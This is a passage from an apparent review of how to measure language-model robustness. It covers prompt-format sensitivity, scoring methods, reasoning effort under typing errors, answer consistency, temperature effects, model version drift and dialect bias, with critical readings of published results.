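| GPT-4 | Warning | 88.3% | 78.4% | 9.9 | 0.3% |

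(The drops are calculated from the averages. Two of the published ones are slightly smaller.)

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the instructions had no significant influence on robustness. This fairly describes the averages over six tasks, but not every task. When GPT-3.5 had to decide whether two questions mean the same, the detailed description cut its accuracy from 85% to 61% on ordinary text and from 82% to 56% on altered text. The gap between the two kinds of text grew only from about 3 points to about 5, even though the model had become far less useful. In one of the inference tasks, the gap was 17 points with the detailed description and 25 with the warning.

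The warning also led GPT-3.5 to give more invalid replies, mostly on altered text. Compared with the basic prompt, the warning widened the gap in invalid replies between altered and ordinary text by about six points, but increased the accuracy drop by less than three. The invalid replies could therefore explain all of the extra loss in accuracy.

Warnings did not help in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) either. When the prompt mentioned possible noise in questions with typing errors, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by a further 4 to 15 points in all four conditions, each with 100 questions. Asking the model to repair the text first was worse on questions about a passage, where accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote details that the answer depended on.

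### Colons, capitals and synonyms

Other researchers have found much larger effects from much smaller changes. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of the prompt, such as the punctuation after "Passage" and "Answer", the capital letters, the spacing and the numbering of the options. They measured the spread, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

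Across 53 classification tasks, each tested with ten random formats, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and the spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In a task that sorts passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised a LLaMA-2 model's accuracy from 4% to 83%. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats.

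A spread is hard to interpret without the number of formats tested, because testing more can only widen it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that testing twenty formats instead of ten would widen the spread by at least five points for about 17% of tasks. Formats also affected models differently. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points with a different format.

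Larger models, solved examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. But *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models and solved examples reduce it, and that a single example reduces it substantially.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, rephrased the instructions. For 25 of their 39 tasks, they had GPT-3.5 generate about 200 paraphrases per task and removed the incorrect ones by hand. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 was asked to compare the lengths of two words and say which was longer. Putting the words in quotation marks raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%. With a different wording of the same question, quotation marks lowered its accuracy from 55% to 24%.

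These are extreme pairs picked from a large collection, so they don't show how much a typical paraphrase matters. The low scores also look like scoring failures. Random guessing between two words would score about 50%, so a model with 4% accuracy either picks the wrong word almost every time or gives replies that the scoring program doesn't accept.

In their main experiment, Mizrahi and colleagues measured how similar the rankings of models were under different instructions, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was between 0.27 and 0.54 for ten simple word tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 for 15 harder tasks. For the harder tasks, they had added an example of the expected answer format to every prompt. The tasks and the set of models also differed, so the example may explain only part of the higher agreement.

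### When the scoring program misses a correct answer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and scored the multiple-choice answers in two ways. The rigid method takes the model's choice to be the permitted answer to which it gives the highest probability. The flexible method has another language model read the whole reply and judge whether it matches the correct answer.

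One of the 12 prompts shows why the rigid method can fail. It tells the model to answer in the form "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction begins with "I", so the probabilities of the letters A to D at that point poorly predict its choice.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's scores under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. With 12 prompts, a range that wide would require a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the true range is probably 1.7.) For an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2, which suggests that rigid scoring exaggerated older models' sensitivity to the prompt too.

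On competition mathematics, a rule-based program that recognises equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as those from the language model judge.

Sclar and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. Changing one feature of the format moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when the reply had to begin with the exact answer, but in only 11% when they compared probabilities. The scoring rule therefore accounts for a large part of the effect. The 11% figure is harder to interpret because comparing probabilities is one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise.

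A published score can still move by tens of points when the format changes and the scoring program stays the same. But the model's skill does not seem to change by that much, at least for models from 2024 and 2025 on ordinary questions. Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Human annotators read Gemma 2's replies to 50 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, each asked with 12 different prompts. The model was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of the questions. On the rest, whether it was right depended on the prompt, but these differences mostly cancelled out in the average.

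Rankings of closely matched models can also change with the prompt. For four open models on GPQA, the average correlation between rankings from different prompts was 0.15 without the judge and only 0.50 with it.

Hua and colleagues did not test shifted inputs, where rigid scoring could cause larger errors. If unusual text makes a model reply in unusual ways, the scoring program will miss more correct answers on the shifted set than on the ordinary one, and the measured drop in accuracy will be too large. A better scorer fixes this only when the reply contains a correct answer. It would not have helped when GPT-3.5 replied that a sentence in AdvGLUE was jumbled, because that reply contained no answer.

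Models used as judges have their own prompts and make mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) recommends testing the prompt that produces the replies separately from the prompt that scores them, since only the first affects the model under test. In Hua and colleagues' study, the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge was 2.0 points when Gemini was the judge and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini was.

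### Reasoning before the answer

Typing errors still lower recent models' scores by several points, as Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues found in *Brittlebench* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.5 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. More reasoning might help, because a model can work out misspelt words before it answers.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by altering one character in a tenth of the words. Keyboard errors replace a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, and swaps exchange two adjacent characters. The researchers tested the OpenAI models on 100 items from each of four datasets, so each percentage below is also a number of items. GPT-4o's results on GSM8K vary greatly with the prompt.

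| GPT-4o on GSM8K | No errors | Keyboard errors | Swaps | Drop from swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 42 | 50 | 40 | 2 |
| Prompt from the main test | 85 | 81 | 67 | 18 |
| Chain-of-thought | 90 | 86 | 70 | 20 |

GPT-4o solves 30 more of the misspelt problems with chain-of-thought than when it answers directly, even though swaps lower its score much more with chain-of-thought. The drop is small with the direct prompt because the model solves so few problems to begin with. On the other three datasets, chain-of-thought made no consistent difference.

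The second comparison used GPT-5.4, with its reasoning either switched off or set to high.

| Dataset | Off: no errors | Off: keyboard | Off: swaps | High: no errors | High: keyboard | High: swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
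| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Keyboard errors lowered scores by an average of 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.8 points with reasoning set to high. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the drop larger, and suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps.

The data are too limited to support so firm a conclusion. If each score came from a separate sample of 400 questions, the 5.5-point difference between the two drops would have a standard error of about 3.6 points. A paired comparison could be more precise, but the study reports none for these runs. The PIQA result also conflicts with the conclusion, since the model did better on the misspelt questions with reasoning than without. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that reasoning reliably corrects for typing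 errors.

Some of the losses on GSM8K may also come from answer keys that no longer match the altered problems. A swap can turn 48 into 84, which changes the problem and usually its answer. Zhu and colleagues found that four smaller models went wrong on 77% of the problems they had previously solved when a swap changed a number, and on 33% when it did not. They note that a model cannot recover the original number from the altered text. Golsefid used automatic checks to test whether the numbers were intact, and found almost no loss from typing noise on GSM8K for o4-mini, a reasoning model.

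Another controlled comparison shows that reasoning helps, but only to a limit. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pairs of logically equivalent questions built on the relations "front" and "behind". At sizes up to n = 1,024, even low reasoning effort raised accuracy from 77.1% to 97.7% on the original versions and from 82.6% to 96.9% on the equivalent versions. The result was quite different at n = 2,048, tested with 200 pairs.

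| Reasoning effort, n = 2,048 | Original version | Equivalent version | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.5% | −0.5 |
| Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 11.5 |
| Medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 23.5 |
| High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 29.0 |

With high reasoning effort, the model scored 27 points higher on the originals than with no reasoning, and 2.5 points lower on the equivalent versions, a loss small enough to be due to chance. The drop from the originals to the equivalent versions therefore grew mainly because the model did better on the originals. As with GPT-4o on GSM8K, a reader who compared only the drops would prefer the setting with the least reasoning.

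Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) altered tests of whether a model can track what other people believe, and found a Claude model more robust with thinking switched on. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that thinking models were less robust to noise than non-thinking ones in most of its scenarios for tool-using agents, often because they invented explanations that made the noise seem reasonable. However, the two groups of models may differ in other ways. More effort can lower accuracy even on unaltered questions. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, it lowered one model's accuracy from 15.5% to 8.0% and raised another's from 59.5% to 74.0%.

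*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids uncertainty about the training data by training models from scratch on artificial tasks. Chain-of-thought reasoning worked on inputs close to the training data but often failed after moderate changes to the task, the length or the format. The result is easy to interpret, but models trained so narrowly are weak evidence of what GPT-5.4 will do.

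### A procedure for evaluators

The right set of prompts depends on who will use the result. A company that will run one fixed prompt in its product needs scores for that prompt only, and Sclar and colleagues accept a single format in that case. The company should choose the prompt using one set of questions and then test it on new ones. If it tries fifty prompts on the test questions and reports the best score, part of that score will be luck.

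An evaluator who wants to describe a model more generally should keep the model version, the limit on answer length and the scoring rule the same across ordinary and shifted inputs, but vary the wording and layout of the instructions. A dozen versions may be enough, since Hua and colleagues got similar results on ARC-Challenge from 12 prompts and from more than 100. Drawing a random wording for each question and repeating the whole test several times, as Mizrahi and colleagues did for OpenAI's models, takes less computation. In a robustness test, the ordinary and shifted versions of a question should get the same instructions.

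Evaluators should report results separately for each type of solved example and each level of reasoning effort, because averaging over them would hide the effects described above. It is useful to test the model with no examples, with ordinary examples and with examples that match the shifted inputs. The difference in scores between the last two conditions gives an estimate of how much of the lost performance a few matching examples can recover. Evaluators should also include the reasoning setting that users get by default.

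With m prompts, the average drop is

(1/m) · Σ (A_p − B_p)

and the smallest and largest values of A_p − B_p show how much it depends on the prompt. Both scores in each difference must come from the same prompt. Subtracting GPT-4o's direct score on swapped text from its chain-of-thought score on clean text would give a drop of 50 points, which no single prompt produced.

Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for products in which users write their own prompts:

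combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

where "best" and "average" are a model's highest and mean accuracy over all the prompts. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B reached 74% with its best prompt but averaged 17%, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A model that scored a steady 50% with every prompt would get 0.50 and rank higher, as it should for users who won't search for the best wording.

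A report of the results should include:

- A_p and B_p for every prompt, with the number of questions and the full text of the prompts
- separate counts of right, wrong, refused, unfinished and unreadable replies, for ordinary and for shifted inputs
- the reasoning setting, the limit on answer length and the source of any solved examples
- the scoring rule, including the judge's prompt if there is a judge, and how often people agreed with it on a sample of replies to shifted inputs

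## Measuring whether answers stay the same

Gemma 2's answers to the GPQA science questions often changed with the prompt, while its average accuracy stayed fairly steady. To find such changes, an evaluator has to ask the same thing more than once and compare the answers. Researchers use "consistency" for four different results of such a comparison:

- over repeated runs: the model gives the same answer when it receives exactly the same text again
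- over equivalent wordings: the model gives the same answer when the text changes but the question doesn't
- over versions: an updated model gives the same answers as the one it replaces
- being right every time: the model answers correctly on every try, and sometimes on every variant of the question too

Only being right every time requires correct answers. A model that picks option B whatever the question is perfectly consistent in the other senses.

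### A steady average over changing answers

In this invented example, a model answers five questions, each asked in four equivalent wordings. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
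| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | |

The model scores 60% under every wording, so its accuracy doesn't drop between any two. Yet two of the five answers flip between wordings B and C, and the model is right under every wording on only 40% of the questions. Another model that got questions 1 to 3 right and 4 and 5 wrong under every wording would also score 60%, but its answers would never flip.

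Both models give the same number of right answers when each question is asked once. Their difference in consistency matters to an insurer whose customers describe the same kind of damage in different words and expect the same decision.

### Splitting the variance between questions and wordings

*Brittlebench*, in its October 2026 version, turns such a table into a score. Romanou and colleagues start from the variance of all the ones and zeros and split it into two parts:

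total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance between questions is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The variance within a question comes from answers that flip between wordings. If a share s of the answers to a question is right, its own variance is s(1 − s), which is zero for a question that never flips and 0.25 for one that is right half the time. For the invented table:

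- total: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- within questions: (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 5 = 0.10
- between questions: (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.6²) / 5 = 0.14

The brittleness score is the within-question part divided by the total, here 0.10 / 0.24, or 42%. The model whose answers never flip has a score of zero. To score a model over several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the within-question parts, then divide by the sum of the totals.

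By this measure, wording accounts for roughly half of the variance for most of the six open-weight models tested, and more than about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

These shares are a poor way to compare a strong model with a weak one, because the total variance shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose a strong model gets 90 of 100 questions right under every wording and is right half the time on the other ten. Its accuracy is 95% and its brittleness score is 0.025 / 0.0475, or 53%. A weaker model always gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and is right half the time on the other 20. Its accuracy is 60% and its brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.24, or 21%. The weaker model changes its answers on twice as many questions, but its score is less than half the strong model's. The within-question variance is a better basis for comparing them, since it is 0.025 for the strong model and 0.05 for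 the weaker one.

The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and on GPQA, but for less on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA, so the models differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. They do not regard this as a flaw in either benchmark.

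The score also depends on which edits the evaluator includes, since harsher ones produce more flips. It counts only changes between right and wrong answers, so a model that switches from one wrong answer to another appears stable.

### What Brittlebench changes, and how much accuracy it costs

Brittlebench has four groups of edits. Word-level edits damage the text itself. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. In the fourth group, GPT-4o paraphrases the question by changing its words, changing its syntax or rewriting it without restrictions.

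The table gives the accuracy drop in points for each word-level edit, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompts. Claude ran at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, with a 50% chance for each word | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Common small words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 |
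| Spaces added around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| One to ten spaces inserted after about a tenth of the characters | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Words merged, with a 30% chance for each word | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Words split, with a 30% chance for each word | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The main results report only the worst edit in each group. For Claude, this is stray spaces, with a drop of 6.5 points, and for GPT-5 it is typing errors, with a drop of 9.3. Reporting the worst of six edits tends to overstate the drop, because which edit is worst depends partly on chance. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the drops depend on the choice of benchmarks, run from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. They overlap so much that the results don't establish which model is more robust.

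Text with typing errors in half its words is also much worse than most people's typing, and some of the questions may no longer be answerable. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest edits, and it found only five that had lost crucial information. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it. If that figure refers to the same yes-or-no judgement, the experts must have judged roughly 6% of their sample damaged, since GPT-5 accepted almost every example. Guessing on 6% of the questions would lower Claude's score by about three points, which is most of its loss from typing errors.

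The abstract's largest average loss, about 21%, matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a frontier model. It lost 21.6 points when its questions had five quotation marks at each end. With the same marks, Claude lost 1.9 points and GPT-5 lost 0.8.

Paraphrasing the questions lowered the scores of Claude and most of the open-weight models by about a point or less, and GPT-5's by up to 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues note that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by standardising its language.

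Programming tasks show how an edit can spoil an answer without affecting the model's understanding. On HumanEval, where models complete short Python functions, word-level edits reduced the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the damaged words into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the program wouldn't run.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours. One such swap lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. With no solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, equivalent to between one and two swaps, but only 0.63 for added line breaks. At least for these models, rankings are therefore fairly stable under the mildest edits but quite sensitive to padding with line breaks.

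Romanou and colleagues also tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning makes Claude Opus 4.5 more robust to three of the word-level edits. The edits lowered its accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without reasoning and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it. Reasoning improved accuracy on both the original and the edited text and made the drop 0.41 points smaller, but the edits increased errors by 34–35% either way.

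### What a single run cannot separate

Romanou and colleagues ran each model once on each version of a question. If a model answers differently after an edit, the edit may be responsible, or the model might have answered differently anyway. Their full formula therefore has a third part:

total variance = between questions + between wordings + between runs of the same wording

In the invented table, the model might be answering questions 3 and 4 at random, whatever the wording. The 0.10 would then come entirely from variation between runs, and wording would have no effect. A table with one run per cell would look the same if the differences came from wording, so Romanou and colleagues treat their figures for wording as upper limits.

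Claude's accuracy was 1.5 points higher with five spaces added at each end of the question and 1.0 point higher with line breaks added. Blank space doesn't help anyone answer a question, so these gains may be chance. If so, drops of one or two points could be chance as well. Running the unedited questions several times would show how much the score varies from run to run.

### How sampling settings change the result

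A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then picks one. The temperature T controls this choice by changing each probability p to

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest token, and at T = 0 the program always takes it.

Suppose a model answers questions with a single letter. It gives the right letter a probability of 60% on one question and 40% on another, with the rest on one wrong letter. At temperature 1, it answers correctly half the time on average, and two runs agree 52% of the time. At temperature 0.1, it gets the first question right 98% of the time and the second 2% of the time. At temperature 0, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore raises agreement between runs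 from 52% to 100%, while average accuracy stays at 50%.

Temperature has a similar effect on measured drops in accuracy. If typing errors lower the probability of the right letter on one question from 95% to 60%, an evaluator measures a drop of 35 points at T = 1 and none at T = 0. If they lower it from 60% to 45%, and a wrong letter becomes the most likely, the evaluator measures a drop of 15 points at T = 1 and 100 at T = 0. These differences may or may not cancel out when averaged over many questions.

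*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should not rely on one deterministic run. It reports that such tests of instruction-following understate both what models can do and how fragile they are. A model that looked perfectly reliable on the standard prompts often failed on paraphrased, reordered or noisy ones. This is good evidence against testing a single prompt but weaker evidence for sampling, because evaluators can also test paraphrases at temperature zero. Running the same paraphrases at several temperatures would separate the effect of wording from the effect of sampling.

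Their argument about rare answers depends more on sampling. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous reply, a test at temperature zero will normally miss it, however many times the evaluator repeats the question. But users of a product with a higher temperature will sometimes get that reply.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers in practice. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. On a commercial service, that order can depend on which other users' requests the computer is processing at the same time. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can make "butter" the more probable word, and everything after that word may differ too.

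In earlier work, accuracy on one set of questions varied by ten points or more over repeated runs at temperature zero. Romanou and colleagues assume that such variation is negligible when they reduce their formula to two parts. If Claude varied anywhere near that much, most of its losses in Brittlebench would be no larger than the variation between runs. But the variation in that earlier work is an extreme case, and final answers usually vary less than the text around them.

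### Right on every try

In an automated process that handles thousands of simple cases, always being right may matter more than always giving matching answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, test whether models are always right using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. The variants therefore test whether a skill carries over to a similar task, which is broader than testing whether an answer stays the same when only the wording changes.

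The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the weakest model in the main chart scored 18.6%.

A model would score lower under the stricter rule even if its errors were random. Each family has four questions with four tries each, so a model with 97% accuracy per reply and independent errors would get all 16 replies right for only 61% of families. The five best models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in some families. They don't entirely lack the skill in those families, because all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

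People make slips too, so a rule that allowed none would also lower their scores. The 85.8% can be compared only with a human score calculated the same way.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. The exam is therefore weaker evidence about requests that contain only text. Kelly and colleagues also tested only single replies, without tools, so their results don't cover lapses partway through a long task.

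In May and June 2026, the researchers wrote candidate questions for the exam and gave each one four times to five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 replies was wrong and people would find a failure absurd. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because it leaves out those that all five models got right every time.

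Some questions probably qualified because of a single wrong reply. If each reply to an ordinary question has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 20 replies is 33%. The five models used for the selection, which did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, may also be at a disadvantage, just as T5 was in BOSS.

### New versions under an old name

Developers update the models behind products such as ChatGPT, sometimes without changing the name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the study, published that July, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

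The result spread quickly, and some reports mistook a test of different questions for repeated runs of one question. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem ...*, wrote that GPT-4 had correctly identified 17077 as prime 97.6% of the times it was asked. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* correctly reported that the test used a series of 500 numbers.

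Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out the more serious problem that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tested the same models on 500 non-prime (composite) numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always "composite" in June. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in which answer they usually guessed.

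Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. One of their tables gives different figures for GPT-4 in June and GPT-3.5 in March. If the results for the primes are unchanged from the original test, the scores on the composites can be calculated by subtraction.

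| Version | Primes | Composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 91.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| Looking only at the last digit | 100% | 67% | 84% |

The published breakdown for GPT-4 in June gives exactly these figures, which supports the assumption.

The last row gives the score for a simple rule that classifies a number as composite if it is even or ends in 5, and as prime otherwise. The rule correctly classifies about 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the study's range, and scores as well as GPT-4 did in March. So even the revised test doesn't show that the March version could do more than spot easy cases. Chen, Zaharia and Zou print replies in which the March version correctly rejected 16450 as a prime because it is even and 9175 because it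 is divisible by 5, but wrongly found that dividing 4323 by 3 leaves a remainder.

This also explains why the two teams disagree about GPT-4 in March. To rule out such shortcuts, Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, which make up about one in twenty composites in this range. The March version could therefore have recognised most composites in the range and still called nearly all of the ones they used prime.

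Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a given prompt. Most of the capability comes from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often, while frequent fine-tuning can change the behaviour. The revised study has good evidence of a change in behaviour. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 had stopped writing it out by June, and its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters in March to four.

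The effect of this is clearer in another of the study's tasks, where the models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.

| Counting happy numbers | No request for reasoning | Request for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4, June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

When prompts didn't ask for reasoning, the June version did slightly better than the March version. It did worse only where the March version reasoned and the June version didn't. These results don't show that the June version had lost the ability to count happy numbers, but people whose prompts relied on the old behaviour still got wrong answers.

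Formatting caused similar reversals. GPT-4's June version put formatting marks around its code, which cut the share of programs that ran as submitted from 52% to 10%. With the marks removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%, a gain of nine problems out of 50 that could be due to chance. The accuracy of a program that used GPT-4 to look up answers in Wikipedia rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, apparently in part because the March version often replied in a format the program couldn't read.

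Accuracy understates how many answers changed between versions. On a medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. So between 4.2% and 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and up to 4.0% went from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's score fell by only 0.8 points, although 27.9% of its answers changed.

Some of these answers would have changed without any update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey at temperature 0.1. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, while the March and June versions disagreed on 27%. Most of the difference between versions therefore came from the update. The published medical results don't include this comparison, so they don't show how much of the 12.2% was variation between runs.

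## Measuring bias when the inputs shift

A model's average score can hide differences between groups of people. If one user in ten writes in a dialect and accuracy falls by ten points for those users alone, the overall score falls by only one point.

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three findings, and each needs its own measure:

- The model is less accurate on one group's language. The measure is its accuracy on questions in the standard language minus its accuracy on the same questions in the group's dialect.
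- The model judges people differently when only a cue to their group changes. Often no judgement is correct, so the measure is a difference in rates. If a model rejects 30 of 100 applicants who write in dialect, and 22 of 100 when the same letters are in Standard English, the difference is 8 points.
- A gap that exists on ordinary inputs grows on shifted ones. The measure is the gap after the shift minus the gap before it.

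In this invented example, an evaluator adds typing errors to questions from both groups.

| Questions | Standard English | Dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typing errors | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Typing errors, model 1 | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Typing errors, model 2 | 80% | 66% | 14 points |

With A and B again standing for accuracy before and after the shift, S for the standard language and D for the dialect, the widening is

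(B_S − B_D) − (A_S − A_D)

which is zero for model 1 and 8 points for model 2. Model 1 handles typing errors badly for everyone, so better handling of typing errors would help both groups equally. Model 2 has a further problem with typing errors in dialect, which a test on Standard English alone would miss.

### Reasoning questions in African American English

African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which some researchers call African American English, is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. It is rare in training data, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts its share at 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. One reason, according to *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), is that automatic filters often classify non-standard writing as low quality and remove it. But even 0.007% of ten trillion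 tokens is 700 million tokens, so a large model's training data probably includes some AAVE.

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions about programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other AAVE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAVE checked that they kept the essential information. The table gives percentage accuracy on the resulting benchmark, ReDial. The drops are the published ones, so some differ by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the rounded scores.

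| Model | Direct: standard | Direct: AAVE | Drop | Chain-of-thought: standard | Chain-of-thought: AAVE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 86.8 | 81.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 6.7 | 70.6 | 59.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | 75.9 | 71.1 | 4.9 |

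Most of GPT-4o's large drop comes from one task. With the direct prompt, it got 141 fewer questions right in AAVE than in Standard English, and 113 of those were among the 240 planning questions, which ask how long a set of jobs takes when some can run at the same time. On the other 976 questions, its accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on the AAVE planning questions from 31% to 66%, so it could solve many of the problems it got wrong with the direct prompt. It may have worked through the Standard English versions without being asked but answered the AAVE versions immediately.

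For o1-preview, 23 of the 32 lost questions were about logic. (The paper's labels for logic and mathematics appear to be swapped, because its overall scores come out right only if they are exchanged.)

Lin and colleagues also tested whether models do worse on AAVE only because it is harder to predict. They added typing errors to the Standard English questions until the text was as unpredictable to the model as the AAVE text. The two larger models in this test still did worse on AAVE. Inserting AAVE grammar by rule lowered performance less than the human rewrites did.

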